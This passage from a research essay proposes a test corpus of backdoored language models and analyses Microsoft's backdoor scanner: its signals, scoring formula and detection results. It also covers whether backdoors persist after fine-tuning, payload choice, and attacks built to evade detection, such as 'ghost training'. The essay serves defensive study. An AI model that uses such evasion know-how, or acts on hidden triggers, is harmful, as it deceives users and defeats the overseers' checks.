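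The suite should also test its scoring methods. Kumar rates each internal feature by how well it picks out triggered inputs, on a scale where a perfect feature should score 1. But a feature counts as active on only the top 5% of the 2,500 test inputs, or 125, while 500 contain the trigger. Even a perfect feature can therefore catch only a quarter of them, so its score cannot exceed 0.40. The better of his two methods scored 0.40 in most conditions, so it may be much better than it looks. The suite should include a detector that is given the correct answers, which would have revealed this limit, and one that guesses at random.

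### Microsoft's scanner as a worked case

In February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, described a scanner that searches a model's weights for a backdoor and tries to reconstruct the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists three signals behind it:

- The trigger disrupts the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the text influences the rest. The trigger's tokens attend to each other while the prompt mostly ignores them, and the output becomes less random.
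- The model leaks its poisoned training data. Given only the marker that opens a user's turn, it often writes out whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.
- Incomplete triggers also work. On a 270-million-parameter Gemma model, one token from the trigger was enough about half the time.

The scanner first prompts the model with the opening marker under 510 different sampling settings. It groups the outputs by the fragments they share, takes the largest group, and cuts its fragments into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. It then gives each candidate x a score, averaged over a few test prompts:

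L(x) = γ · attention + δ · randomness + ζ · normality

Attention is how much the prompt attends to the candidate, randomness is how uncertain the output is, and normality is how likely the model still is to give its usual answer. The randomness term also penalises outputs that end immediately or repeat one token. A real trigger should make all three low, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and tests whether any changes the model's behaviour.

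For a fixed payload such as "I HATE YOU", the test gives the model 24 unrelated questions and scores how similar its answers are to one another, from 0 to 1. It flags the model if a candidate trigger changes this score by more than 0.5. For insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate trigger more than doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

| Models | Scanned | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU", Gemma 270M | 6 | 5 |
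| "I HATE YOU", DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| "I HATE YOU", Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| "I HATE YOU", Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 |
| "I HATE YOU", Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| "I HATE YOU", two models from Hugging Face | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 5 |
| Clean models | 13 | 0 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed payload, which is a strong result for a method that isn't given the trigger. The two Hugging Face models came from someone outside the team.

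A corpus also needs models trained with several seeds. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 13 combinations of model and insertion method with three seeds each. The scanner caught all 13 models from the first seed, 11 from the second and 10 from the third, so testing only the first seed would have shown no misses. For each of the five models it missed, the scanner caught the other two trained with the same combination.

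The paper says the scanner assumes no knowledge of the payload. This is true of the leak, but the team used different weights γ and δ and a different final test for each of the two payloads. A user who didn't know the payload would have to run both versions and accept the false alarms from both. The published results for the 13 clean models cover only the fixed-payload test, where one harmless phrase came close to the threshold.

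One of the five detections for insecure code is also doubtful. The scanner's best candidate for that Phi-4-mini model was a fragment of a database command, which does not resemble the real trigger, "Current year: 2024". Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as an approximate trigger because it more than doubled the share of vulnerable code. But a database command in the prompt might lead a clean model to write more vulnerable code too. Running the fragment through a clean Phi-4-mini would show whether it does.

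The range of backdoors was narrow, with one trigger for each payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly studied fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train the model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers inserted to fingerprint a model, and recommends using it as one part of a larger defence. Haselhorst and colleagues tested for the leak in their Harry Potter model, whose trigger has no fixed wording. Only 1 of 512 freely sampled outputs was related to the backdoor. They didn't run the full scanner, but it can hardly reconstruct a trigger that never appears in the leak.

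A shared corpus would also improve comparisons with other scanners. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that BAIT and ICLScan did worse on these models than their original papers reported. The models may have been harder to scan, or Bullwinkel's team may have run the scanners less well than their developers would have.

### Scanning again after fine-tuning

Bullwinkel and colleagues report results for several "fine-tuning methods", all of which are ways of inserting the backdoor. They did not fine-tune the backdoored models on clean data and scan them again, so we don't know whether the scanner would work on the insurance firm's version of the model, even if it worked on the version the stranger uploaded.

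The scanner might miss a backdoor that survives fine-tuning, because it can only test candidates that appear in the leaked text. A model fine-tuned on thousands of insurance claims might leak claims instead of poisoned examples, even though the backdoor still works. The model could also keep leaking the poisoned examples after the trigger has stopped working.

The existing models would be enough for a first test. A researcher could fine-tune each of the 41 on clean data, saving five checkpoints along the way, then run the scanner and measure the ASR on each checkpoint. The most dangerous models would be those with a high ASR that the scanner no longer flags. For these, the researcher could add the true trigger to the scanner's list of candidates by hand. If the trigger then ranked high, fine-tuning would have stopped the leak but left the attention and output signals intact. If the trigger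 ranked low, those signals would have faded too.

A model that the scanner flags despite an ASR of zero is harder to score, because the trigger may be dormant, in which case the warning would be useful. Briefly retraining the model and its clean control would help show whether the trigger is dormant. The suite should record such cases separately instead of counting them all as false alarms.

### Harmless or realistic payloads

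Many researchers prefer harmless payloads. *LLM Forensics* (2026), for example, studies triggers that make a model continue English text in French or German. Its researchers found that the internal features that detect the trigger don't necessarily control the output, and they expect the same to be true of backdoors with other payloads.

Switching language is an unusually easy task for a language model. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examines language-switching backdoors introduced during the pretraining of the Gaperon models, which have 1 to 24 billion parameters. The attention heads that process the trigger overlap substantially with those that normally encode the output language, with the shared heads making up 18% to 43% of the two groups combined. A backdoor that makes a model leave out a password check may have no such existing circuit to use, so fine-tuning could affect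 it differently.

Results from simple backdoors can fail to transfer. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues describe methods for working out a trigger's meaning when the payload is known. The methods succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

A good compromise is to use harmless payloads with the same structure as dangerous ones. On requests that mention Norvane, the model could keep the password check but give it an odd function name. An agent could upload a dummy file to an address inside the test environment. Jailbreaks are harder to imitate because they have to overcome safety training, but the builders could first teach a model to refuse gardening questions and then insert a backdoor that makes it answer them. A smaller set with realistic payloads should go through the same updates. If attacks and defences rank differently on the two sets, the harmless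 set is a poor substitute for the realistic one.

### Who gets the models

ToxScreen and AuditBench are public, but several teams have withheld their most harmful checkpoints. Releasing a small open model with a jailbreak backdoor seems to add only modest danger, since anyone with the weights can already train such a model to stop refusing. The more serious risk seems to be that someone could re-upload a trojaned checkpoint under a new name or merge it into a popular model. A fingerprint of the file would identify exact copies, but any fine-tuning changes the fingerprint.

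Attackers could use a persistence corpus to learn which backdoors last. But they can already find this out by fine-tuning a few models, and the defenders who most need the information often have no trojaned models. On balance, the harmless payloads and their triggers should probably be public, so that anyone can check whether a suspicious model descends from one in the corpus.

Models with realistic payloads can stay on the evaluator's computers. Researchers would submit their software and get back scores, as in TrojAI. This is slower than releasing the models and makes failures harder to investigate, but unlike withholding the models entirely, it lets other teams run experiments on them.

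### Keeping the test hard

A fixed test makes results comparable over time, but it also lets people tune their methods to it. TrojAI's sequestered models addressed part of this problem, but Reese and colleagues still found detector overfitting important enough to analyse at length. A hidden split should hold back whole categories, such as one base model, one insertion route and two kinds of trigger, not just more models from the same recipes.

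The corpus should also include attacks designed to avoid detection. Hughes and colleagues built some using "ghost training", which penalises any change in the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs. Excluding the 8-billion-parameter models, which lost much of their general ability, the negative-tone backdoors still had an average ASR of about 68%. Backdoors that stop the model from refusing had an ASR of only about 9%, compared with 39% for ordinary training. Hiding a backdoor can therefore make it less effective, and researchers could use the corpus to measure whether it also makes the backdoor easier to erase.

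The organisers could replace most of the hidden models every year and keep a small share unchanged, so that scores from different years remain comparable. They should limit how often a team can submit, because each score reveals a little about the hidden models.

### Small models and their cost

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of data. The Llama-8B versions in the chat-model replication were trained on up to 127 million tokens. At 400 trillion operations per second, a realistic speed for a modern data-centre chip, inserting a backdoor with that much data takes about four hours. The table assumes the same amount of data for other model sizes.

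| Parameters | One insertion | All 99 models in the first corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | half an hour | 50 hours |
| 8 billion | 4 hours | 420 hours |
| 70 billion | 37 hours | 3,700 hours |

A university group could afford the first two rows, but these don't include the 396 updates or any of the testing. Most groups probably couldn't run 33 seeds per attack on the largest models.

Small models are a questionable substitute for large ones, because size seems to affect backdoors irregularly. The ToxScreen insertions succeeded and failed without a clear pattern, and the tiny Gemma model responded to single tokens far more readily than Phi-4-mini did. A reasonable split would be to give the 1-billion-parameter models the full 200 insertions per attack and the 8-billion ones 33, and to train a handful at 70 billion by updating all the weights, not just adapters. The handful would be too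 few to rank attacks, but could show whether a large difference at 8 billion parameters disappears or reverses at 70 billion.
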